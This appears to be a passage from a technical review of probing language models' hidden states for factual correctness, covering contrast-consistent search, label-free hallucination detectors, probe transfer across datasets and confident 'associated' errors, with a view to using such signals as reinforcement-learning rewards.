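One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", which is correct, once. The probe gave "Blaenavon" the highest score. If a GRPO group contained these 30 answers and the 29 wrong ones all got the same lower reward, the correct answer would have an advantage of about +5.4 and each wrong one about −0.19. So a reward based on this probe could make a rare correct answer common, which majority voting could not do.

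The same arithmetic applies when the rare answer is wrong, so training would strongly reinforce such errors. On questions that the model mostly got right, the highest-scoring answer was wrong 11% of the time. Overall, the probe beat the majority vote by 2 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tied with it on the base version of that model, and did 3 points worse on the base version of Mistral-7B.

These probes don't carry over well to other tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the model's token confidence, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

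### Correct answers that never come up

Gekhman and colleagues gave "knowing more than one says" an exact definition. Take a question, a set of candidate answers, and a score $S$ that rates each candidate. Let $\Omega$ be all the pairs made up of one correct answer $a$ and one incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that score, is the share of pairs in the right order:

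$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\{S(a) > S(\tilde{a})\}$$

$K$ works like an AUROC for a single question, so it measures the ranking that GRPO depends on. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its hidden states gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Two correct and four incorrect candidates made eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer had the higher output probability in three pairs. When the model was asked whether each answer was correct, the correct one had the higher probability of a "yes" in five pairs. A probe on the hidden states scored the correct answer higher in all eight.

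They repeated this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, using three models and 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In every case, the best output-based score came from asking the model to judge the answer. Asking a model to judge answers can therefore recover some of what it fails to produce, without using its hidden states.

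For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This is the most striking evidence for hidden knowledge, but reinforcement learning could hardly use that knowledge, because a typical group of 64 samples or fewer would almost never contain the correct answer to reward.

The accuracy of choosing among the 1,000 samples gives a better idea of what a reward could achieve:

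| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 points and on choosing the most probable answer by 1.4. A further 8.3 points depended on answers that the experimenters had to supply. Training might do better than choosing once, because each update changes what the model samples next, but this test doesn't show whether it does.

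The probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained could have learned partly to prefer ordinary-looking answers. Its correct examples were the model's greedy answers, while its incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces unusual text. They did check that the probe beat the model's own probabilities, which rules out the simplest version of this concern, that the probe only tracked those probabilities.

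### Readable but not selected

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) looks more closely at how a correct answer can be present in a model's middle layers without becoming its output. Ruscio and Thompson put 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset of facts about people, books and other entities, to eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered between 13.8% and 28.0% of the questions correctly.

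For each failure, they distinguished "read" from "write". The first token of the correct answer is readable if a decoder can pick it out of the intermediate layers. It is written if the final layer scores it highest among tokens that contain a letter or digit. They counted a question as a failure if the correct first token was not written.

The token counted as readable if its best score between 40% and 90% of the model's depth beat every decoy's best score. The decoys were the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. For a birthplace question, they came from other birthplaces, so the layers had to encode more than the fact that the answer was a city.

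They used three readers: the logit lens, a translated lens similar to the tuned lens, and a probe trained on 1,500 separate questions to distinguish correct tokens from decoys. As a control, they trained an identical probe on labels that marked a random candidate as correct.

| Reader | Truth labels used to build it | Failures with a readable correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | 23.2–41.8% |
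| Translated lens | None | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | Once | 27.2–30.8% |
| All three of the above agree | Once, for the probe | 9.8–16.0% |
| Probe trained on random labels | None | 10.0–14.9% |

The ranges cover the eight models. Random guessing among nine candidates would be right 11% of the time, which is close to the control. Each real reader found the correct token about two to four times as often as chance, and two of them did so without truth labels, which is encouraging for label-free rewards. But every reader missed the correct token in most failures. Ranking the correct token above eight decoys is also not enough for a reward, which has to rank the correct answer above the wrong answer that the model gave, and that answer may not be among the decoys.

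Ruscio and Thompson explain these failures by a selection margin, which is the final-layer score $z$ of the correct token $a$ minus that of its strongest rival $b$:

$$M = z_a - z_b$$

If the correct city scores 12.0 and another city scores 13.5, the margin is −1.5 and the model outputs the wrong city. The correct city may still have scored higher than eight other cities halfway through the model. The final hidden state, averaged over prompts, already favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures, and this bias was linked to token frequency. However, removing the direction associated with frequency restored the correct token in at most 5.4% of failures.

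A more direct edit worked much better. It increased the part of the final hidden state that points towards the correct token to the level typical of the model's successes. This made the correct token rank first in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. The edit requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used to find that answer, but it shows how much support would have been enough.

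It also worked on unreadable failures. In pairs of readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. The fact that an answer is readable therefore does not mean that the model was about to give it.

When the edit restored the correct first token and the models continued writing, they gave the correct full answer in only 30.5% to 38.0% of failures. Several names can share a first token, so a model forced to begin with "John" may still name the wrong John. A reward computed at the first token would also fail to distinguish between these names.

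The published figures replace earlier ones that a software mistake had badly distorted. Common implementations normalise the last hidden state before returning it, and the original code normalised it again, so the reconstructed top token matched the model's real one in only 16% to 88% of checks, depending on the model. After the correction, it matched in 96% to 100%. Ruscio and Thompson first concluded that the edit almost never worked on Qwen2.5-3B. In the corrected version, it worked on 90.7% of that model's failures, although the prompts and the set of failures had also changed. They also withdrew their division of models into two types. An agreement reward reads the same hidden states, and the same mistake in a training program could easily go unnoticed because the program would still produce plausible numbers.

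### Does decodable mean known?

Hidden states can indicate that an answer is wrong without revealing the correct one. *DRIFT* trained its detector on answers that GPT-4o had labelled as correct or incorrect, and the detector had the best AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.94 using the answer's hidden states and 0.87 using only the question's, before the model had written anything. The question-only version gives every answer in a group the same score, so it would be useless as a GRPO reward. It could still help decide when a model should say it is unsure.

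The DRIFT detectors have between 3 and 37 million parameters, while a linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has about 4,000. A larger detector or probe is more likely to work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. Control tasks address this by measuring how well the same detector or probe does on random labels, where there is nothing real to learn. Ruscio and Thompson's trained probe beat its control by 14 to 21 points.

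But random labels also erase patterns unrelated to the individual fact. If "London" is the right birthplace more often than most cities, a probe that simply favours "London" could beat both the decoys and the control. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing relations whose answers are hard to guess, such as spouses, and by removing overlap between training and test questions.

A probe may also be detecting the wording of the answer rather than its correctness. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), when models write their own answers, a baseline with ten features of the visible text matches or beats probes on the hidden states. Correctness labels produced by simple rules can also create a false probe signal that persists in tests on other datasets. The wording baseline in PARALLAX, described in the previous section, also suggests that probes may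 be detecting wording.

The same paper includes a test that excludes such clues. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. Correct and incorrect positions look the same. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54. So even without such clues, hidden states can contain more information about the correct answer than the output does, at least where the model can partly do the task.

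Many tests also make the probe's task easier by offering few candidate answers. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes for the true option were consistently more accurate than the models' own choices. But a probe given four options only has to eliminate three, while a model answering an open question has to find the answer among everything it could write. Ranking a correct answer against the model's own sampled errors, as Gekhman and colleagues do, is a harder and more relevant test.

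The answers detected also depend on the reader. In Ruscio and Thompson's study, the logit lens and the translated lens flagged similar shares of failures, but only 36% to 59% of the failures flagged by either were flagged by both. This overlap is still greater than chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, 13.4% of failures were flagged by all three readers, compared with about 4.6% expected if the readers had flagged failures independently at the same individual rates. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that an answer is decodable only relative to a specified reader, and they avoid calling it a belief. The choice of reader for a reward therefore determines which facts the training can improve.

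Ruscio and Thompson provide evidence that doesn't depend on a reader. For each model, they found between 18 and 45 questions that it answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. They then copied the hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failing one. This restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, while copying a hidden state from a different question did so in at most 12%. In these cases the model could retrieve the fact, and the prompt format determined whether it did.

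In a separate paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) wrote the first token of the correct answer into the response and let the model finish. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. The token gives the model information about the answer as well as helping it recall the answer, so they compared correct openings with wrong ones of the same type that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct openings more confidently. But searching over possible first characters without access to the correct answer brought little improvement, because the models ranked their own wrong openings higher.

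That preference would also be a problem for a reward based on the model's confidence. However, Sok and colleagues found that when the models sampled answers with reasoning, they could also fix most of the errors that the hint had fixed. Reinforcement learning could reach those correct answers if the reward ranked them above the wrong ones.

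## Can truth be read from hidden states without any labels?

The best probes in the last section all learned from answers already marked right or wrong. A method that found the same information without labels could score answers on any subject, including those where nobody has checked the facts. Each label-free method instead assumes that truth corresponds to a particular kind of pattern in hidden states, and its accuracy depends on whether that assumption holds.

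### Statements and their negations

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaces labels with the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so that exactly one is true. CCS runs the model on both and records the hidden state at the last token of each.

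These two hidden states differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. It then searches for a direction $\theta$ along which to read off the probability that a text is true:

$$p = \sigma(\theta^\top h + b)$$

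The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The consistency term, on the left, penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. Giving every text a probability of 0.5 would satisfy it, so the confidence term, on the right, requires at least one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. Here is the loss for four possible readings of the question about cats:

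| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

In the last reading, cats are not mammals, but the loss is as low as in the first. CCS therefore doesn't distinguish a probe that is right about everything from one that is wrong about everything. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy with the probe's answers as given and with them reversed, then reported the higher figure, which uses the test labels to make one binary choice. They also describe a way to make this choice without labels, using statements joined by "and".

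The researchers tested CCS on six models, all now old, using ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They balanced the datasets so that each answer was right equally often, which itself requires labels. One model had seen most of the datasets in training. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made them give each answer equally often. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%.

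CCS also stayed accurate when a model's output got worse. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model internally represented correct answers that it didn't output. However, the unfamiliar kind of prompt may just have disrupted the output, since they note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

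### Other features that fit equally well

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the question can behave this way.

Suppose a probe outputs $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. But the probe only detects whether a question mentions an animal. The same construction works for any other property, so a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth.

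They also prove that for any probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with exactly the same loss. It is built by replacing both of the original probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever its answers differ from the chosen ones, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term stays the same because the sum was 0.1 above one and is now 0.1 below. The confidence term also stays the same if it is corrected to treat probabilities near one like probabilities near zero.

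These proofs show that misleading probes exist, but they don't show that CCS will find them. A single direction in the hidden states can't represent every property, and the search tends to find whichever suitable feature is most prominent. That feature could still be truth, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice.

In one experiment, researchers used CCS to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, after adding the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs it perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. A probe trained on labels still worked well, so the hidden states still contained the information about the reviews.

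*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation for this result. The random word might not cancel out, even though both texts in a pair end with it, because a model may also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" occurring together with "banana". The difference between the two texts then depends on the random word. Subtracting the averages removes only what all the pairs share, so the banana pairs remain separate from the shed pairs.

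Unlike examples that end in "Banana", opinions are common in real text, so Farquhar and colleagues inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" into reviews at random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. They caution that the probe may have been detecting only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, rather than tracking beliefs.

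In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS runs then matched her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this on three other models, because ordinary CCS was highly accurate on all three. So the effect of an unstated opinion may depend on the model.

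Even harmless changes to a prompt's wording can affect the accuracy of CCS. To score a freely written answer, one can ask the model whether the answer is true or false and apply CCS to that question. A reward based on CCS would work the same way. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, accuracy was poor with a plain prompt and better when the prompt also told the model to take each question literally, although the correct labels were the same in both cases.

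Burns had anticipated that a model might contain several truth-like features, but suggested that there would be few enough to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs is also consistent under negation. Neither has counted the features. Common misconceptions are the main worry for factual accuracy, because what most people think matches the truth on most questions but differs on the ones where a model needs correcting.

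Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the pair found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth and argued that no consistency property is enough by itself to identify truth.

### Attempts to repair the method

Laurito and colleagues remove distracting features before the search begins. They average the two hidden states in each pair, which cancels whatever distinguishes the true text from the false one. They then cluster the pairs with similar averages, so that the banana pairs are grouped together, and do the subtraction step within each cluster. With Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS on the banana-and-shed type of test from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on labels.

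Clustering removes features that are the same in both texts of a pair, but it would leave a widespread misconception in place, because a misconception favours one text over the other just as the truth does. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't separate what a model knows from knowledge that it is simulating.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the confidence term matters for a different reason from the one Burns and colleagues gave. Along many directions, the hidden states hardly vary, so both probabilities stay near 0.5 and add up to about one whatever the texts are about. The confidence term makes the search favour directions with a lot of variation, where consistency is informative.

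They replaced the two terms with a single aim. One version of it amounts to finding the direction $\theta$, of length one, that minimises

$$\sum_i (\theta^\top h_i^+)(\theta^\top h_i^-)$$

A pair at 2 and −2 along the direction contributes −4, while a pair at 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only −0.01, even though both are perfectly consistent. This problem has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. The solution also ranks directions by a score that measures how strongly each one reverses between the two texts. The data probably isolate a single feature if the top score is far above the rest, but not if several scores are close together. Checking this requires no labels.

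The new version was about as accurate as CCS, whose accuracy varied widely across nine datasets. On Llama-2-7b, CCS was right 99% of the time about which country a city is in and 87% of the time about film reviews. It was right 54% of the time on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and 59% of the time on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event.

The method can go wrong on ordinary data that nobody has tampered with, as it did on COPA. Schouten and Bloem read the highest- and lowest-scoring examples and saw that the top direction tracked whether an option described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. The ranked list had shown that COPA contained more than one feature, but a person had to read examples and then use labels to find out which was which.

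### Learning from disagreement and variation

Other methods make no use of negation. Semantic entropy assumes that a model which doesn't know the answer will give answers with different meanings when asked repeatedly. One samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03.

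Entropy can also be low when the answer is wrong. In Orgad and colleagues' example of the Welsh town, where 29 of the 30 answers were wrong, the entropy is about 0.15, low enough to look like near-certain knowledge.

Computing semantic entropy requires sampling many responses, so in 2024 Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which predict from the hidden states of a single response whether the entropy would be high or low. The probes are trained on entropy computed from the model's own samples, so they need no truth labels. But a probe that learned this target perfectly would make the same mistakes as semantic entropy, including the one about the Welsh town.

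As a GRPO reward, semantic entropy has the same flaw as the question-only detector in *DRIFT*, because it gives every answer in a group the same score. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy could still score the answers differently, since it reads each answer's hidden states, but that training doesn't teach it to score true answers higher.

HaloScope, a 2024 method by Du and colleagues, does score individual answers. It collects the hidden states of many unlabelled answers, finds the few directions in which they vary most, and provisionally marks each answer as true or hallucinated by its position along those directions. It then trains a small network on these marks. The method assumes that hallucinated answers stand out along those directions. This resembles the assumption that failed in the banana and shed example, since the largest variation could just as well come from the answers'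 length or topic.

MIND, which Su and colleagues published in the same year, creates its training data automatically. It cuts off a Wikipedia article before a name, lets the model continue, and checks whether the continuation matches the article. It then trains a classifier to distinguish matching from non-matching continuations by their hidden states. No person labels the data, but the labels come from comparison with Wikipedia, so the classifier's training still relies on outside information about what is true.

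Two tests from 2026 compared some of these signals on TriviaQA with probes trained on labels. One is in *DRIFT*. The other is by Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, who used a model that reasons at length before it answers. The figures are AUROC:

| Signal | Qwen2.5-7B (*DRIFT*) | Qwen3-8B with reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) |
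|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| HaloScope | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Detector trained on labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The signals found without labels fell by 20 and 31 points between the two tests, while those found with labels fell by 7. Long reasoning may be the cause, because the same answer can follow many different chains of thought, and differences in style between them can obscure the signal. Zhang and colleagues found that including the reasoning sometimes made hallucinations harder to detect. But the two tests also used different models, prompts and graders, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

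The higher figures for HaloScope also need some caution. *DRIFT* used the best layer for each method and dataset, and finding that layer requires labels. It also lists identical HaloScope scores for two models on two datasets, which may be a copying mistake, though this doesn't affect the TriviaQA figure above.

### Answers that survive a disturbance

Zhang and colleagues' own method, answer-agreement representation shaping (ARS), assumes that true answers are more stable than false ones. If a model has good grounds for an answer, a small disturbance to its hidden state shouldn't change that answer.

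The model first writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. ARS then adds random noise at the last token of the reasoning, to the hidden state from which the model predicts the next token. The model continues from there and may reach a different answer. For example, when asked for the spiciest part of a chili pepper, Qwen3-8B correctly named the placenta, the white tissue that holds the seeds, and gave the same answer after light noise. ARS repeats this six times per question, and the same model judges whether each new answer agrees with the original.

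From these judgements, ARS learns a linear map that turns the hidden state of an answer into a new vector $z$. The model itself doesn't change. Training pulls the original answer's vector towards that of an agreeing answer, $z^+$, and away from those of disagreeing answers, $z^-$, by minimising

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_{z^-}e^{\text{sim}(z,z^-)/\tau}}$$

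where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. Once the map exists, scoring an answer takes no noise or extra samples. One applies the map and passes the result to a detector.

None of this requires knowing which answers are true, so Zhang and colleagues provide a bound on how often a detector that uses the new vectors will be wrong:

$$\Pr(\text{error}) \le C(1-\eta) + e_\alpha$$

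Here $\eta$ is the probability that the map places the original answer at least as close to an agreeing answer as to a disagreeing one, and $C$ is a constant. Training raises $\eta$, which shrinks this part of the bound. An answer's stability $\alpha$ is the probability that it survives the noise, and $e_\alpha$ is the lowest error rate achievable by calling answers true if their stability exceeds some threshold and false otherwise.

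Training on agreement cannot reduce $e_\alpha$. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, 700 are true and always survive, 200 are false and survive 30% of the time, and 100 are false and always survive. The best cutoff rejects the 200 but accepts the 100, so $e_\alpha$ is 10%, and the bound stays at 10% even with a perfect map. Stable false answers do occur. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that come from strong associations, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors.

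Measuring $e_\alpha$ requires labels. Zhang and colleagues measured it for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that classifying answers by stability alone was correct 80.7% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were right. If the model had solved 80% of the problems, calling every answer true would have done almost as well.

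The bound also applies to a probe trained on truth labels after the map is applied. With this probe, ARS raised the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.79 to 0.84 on TruthfulQA, from 0.87 to 0.92 on TriviaQA and from 0.78 to 0.90 on GSM8K. These useful gains show that agreement can improve a labelled probe, but they don't show that it can replace the labels.

Zhang and colleagues also report an even larger improvement, from 0.67 to 0.87 on TruthfulQA, for a detector they call CCS and list as needing no labels. But their appendix describes training it on "positive–negative" pairs with cross-entropy, a loss that needs a target for every example. If "positive" and "negative" stand for true and hallucinated answers, this version does use labels. The appendix also describes testing it on differences between pairs of vectors, which may be easier than judging one answer at a time. The 0.87 therefore doesn't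 prove that truth can be read without labels.

HaloScope uses labels only to choose its settings. With HaloScope as the detector, ARS raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.71 on TruthfulQA and from 0.56 to 0.68 on TriviaQA. These gains are probably a fairer estimate of what stability adds when labels play only a small part.

### Where labels still enter

All these methods except plain semantic entropy either use truth labels somewhere in practice or leave open a choice that people usually make with labels.

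| Method | What replaces labels in training | Where truth labels enter |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | A statement and its negation can't both be true | Balancing the data; deciding which end of the direction means "true" |
| Ranked directions (Schouten and Bloem) | The same | Deciding which direction is truth, and which end of it |
| Semantic entropy | Nothing, as there is no training | Evaluation, and a threshold if one is needed |
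| Semantic entropy probe | Disagreement among the model's own samples | Evaluation, and any choice of layer or threshold by accuracy |
| HaloScope, as Zhang and colleagues ran it | Position along the directions of largest variation | Sign, cutoff, number of directions, and choice of the final network |
| MIND | Nothing; Wikipedia supplies the labels | Training |
| ARS, the map | Whether an answer survives noise | Choice of layer, strength of the noise and other settings |
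| ARS, the probe | Nothing | Training |

Some of these uses require very few labels. Deciding which end of a direction means "true" is a binary choice that a few dozen labelled answers would usually settle. If the sign is wrong, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 has one of 0.13 instead, and a reward built on it would favour falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues set aside 100 labelled answers per dataset to choose settings. Someone with 100 labels could also train a small probe on them directly, and a "label-free" method would have to outperform that probe.

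### Do truth probes carry over to new subjects?

If some labels are unavoidable, it would be useful to collect them once, on a subject where checking is easy, and use the resulting probe on other subjects. Early results were encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon product reviews and got an average accuracy of 71.8% across their datasets, slightly higher than when they trained it on each dataset separately. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b with labelled statements about some subjects, such as animals and inventions, and tested them on others, with accuracy between 69% and 97%.

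Levinstein and Herrmann then tested their six probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five did worse than chance, with accuracies as low as 37%. Including some negated statements in the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 63%.

Schouten and Bloem's results suggest why. In Llama-2, they found one direction that tracks whether a sentence is true and another that tracks whether it would be true without its "not". The two differ on "Paris is not in Spain", which is true but would be false without the "not". They always agree on sentences with no negation, so a probe trained only on those could learn either direction and be just as accurate on similar sentences.

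*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same kind of ambiguity between the truth and the answer that a context prescribes. If the two always match in the training data, a probe may learn to detect the prescribed answer instead of the truth. Only test cases in which the two differ can reveal this mistake. A reward also needs to be tested on such cases, because it is meant to correct answers where the usual stand-ins for truth fail.

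The largest test of transfer so far is by Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, who trained over 2,000 probes on labelled answers. They kept the amount of training data constant and made it less and less like the test data. Their measure works by discarding answers, starting with those the probe trusts least, and tracking how good the remaining ones are. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe on the middle layer:

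| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, just the probability of the answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, nearly every kind of probe beat the plain probability of the answer only when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. The one exception, at 0.59, combines a probe with that probability. Probes on middle layers carried over to other datasets better than probes on the last layer, and averaging over all the tokens of a response worked better than reading a single token. These choices made little difference on data from the training dataset, so a researcher who tested only on that data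 could easily miss their effect.

Hidden states still contain information about correctness on new data, since probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still worked. But the relationship between hidden states and correctness changes across datasets, and a fixed probe can't adjust to that change.

The results in *DRIFT* look much better. When its detector was trained on one set of questions and tested on another, the AUROC was mostly between 0.75 and 0.93. But its four datasets contain only short questions with short answers, and its main comparison leaves out the probability of the answer, which did well in the tests by Stacey and colleagues.

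On long answers, where outside fact-checking costs the most, the probes that Stacey and colleagues tested barely generalized to new data. This was partly due to how they graded answers. When a language model replaced the automatic score, the results on new data rose to between 0.08 and 0.14, which is still weak. Two of their three long-answer datasets also consist of news summaries, where the grading concerns faithfulness to an article more than knowledge of the world. Even so, a probe trained on trivia is unlikely to rank biographies correctly by accuracy. A better way to reward accurate biographies would be to follow Prasad and colleagues, who trained their probes on labelled claims from long answers.

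## Do internal signals reveal confident errors?

Internal signals detect many of the errors a model makes when guessing. They do much worse on confident errors, because a model can recall a falsehood much as it recalls a fact. The detection scores in earlier sections mostly average over both kinds of error, so a signal with a good average can still miss the confident ones, which are the most important for an agreement reward to penalise.

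### False answers that resemble recall

If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it may be relying on how often the two names appear together in training text. The same model may name a likely city when asked where an obscure person was born, even though it has no information about that person. Cheang and colleagues call the Obama error an associated hallucination and the guess an unassociated one.

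Obama is only their illustration. Their data consist of 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name, so that the rest of the computation had to proceed without it, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions before ($P$) and after ($Q$):

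$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

If everything else counts as one alternative, a fall in the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.28, while a fall in the probability of a guessed city from 0.30 to 0.25 gives about 0.002. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. By this rule, LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

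Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separate each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
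| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The hidden states suggest why. At layer 25, the last-token states for different unassociated errors still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, apparently because they mostly reflected the shared wording of the questions. For correct answers and associated errors, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2 as the model added information about each person, and the states of these two groups overlapped almost completely.

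Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers kept as they were, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. It also refused 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead of unassociated ones raised the refusal rate for associated errors to only 33%.

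Associated errors are more common on subjects people are likely to ask about. Cheang and colleagues sorted the people they asked about into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 14% and 34%, so associated errors made up almost a third of that group's mistakes.

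### Do hidden states show recall or truth?

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether what it recalls is true. Their results fit this conclusion well but don't establish it for language models in general.

Part of the result follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. Every associated error depends on the person's name more than the average correct answer does, so a detector that picks up this dependence can hardly separate associated errors from correct answers. They acknowledge this for attention, but point out that corrupting the hidden states directly also affected both groups in similar ways.

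The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. If correct answers are spread evenly around their average divergence, about half fall below it and would have counted as unassociated if they had been wrong. A different threshold would change the counts, and probably the AUROCs too.

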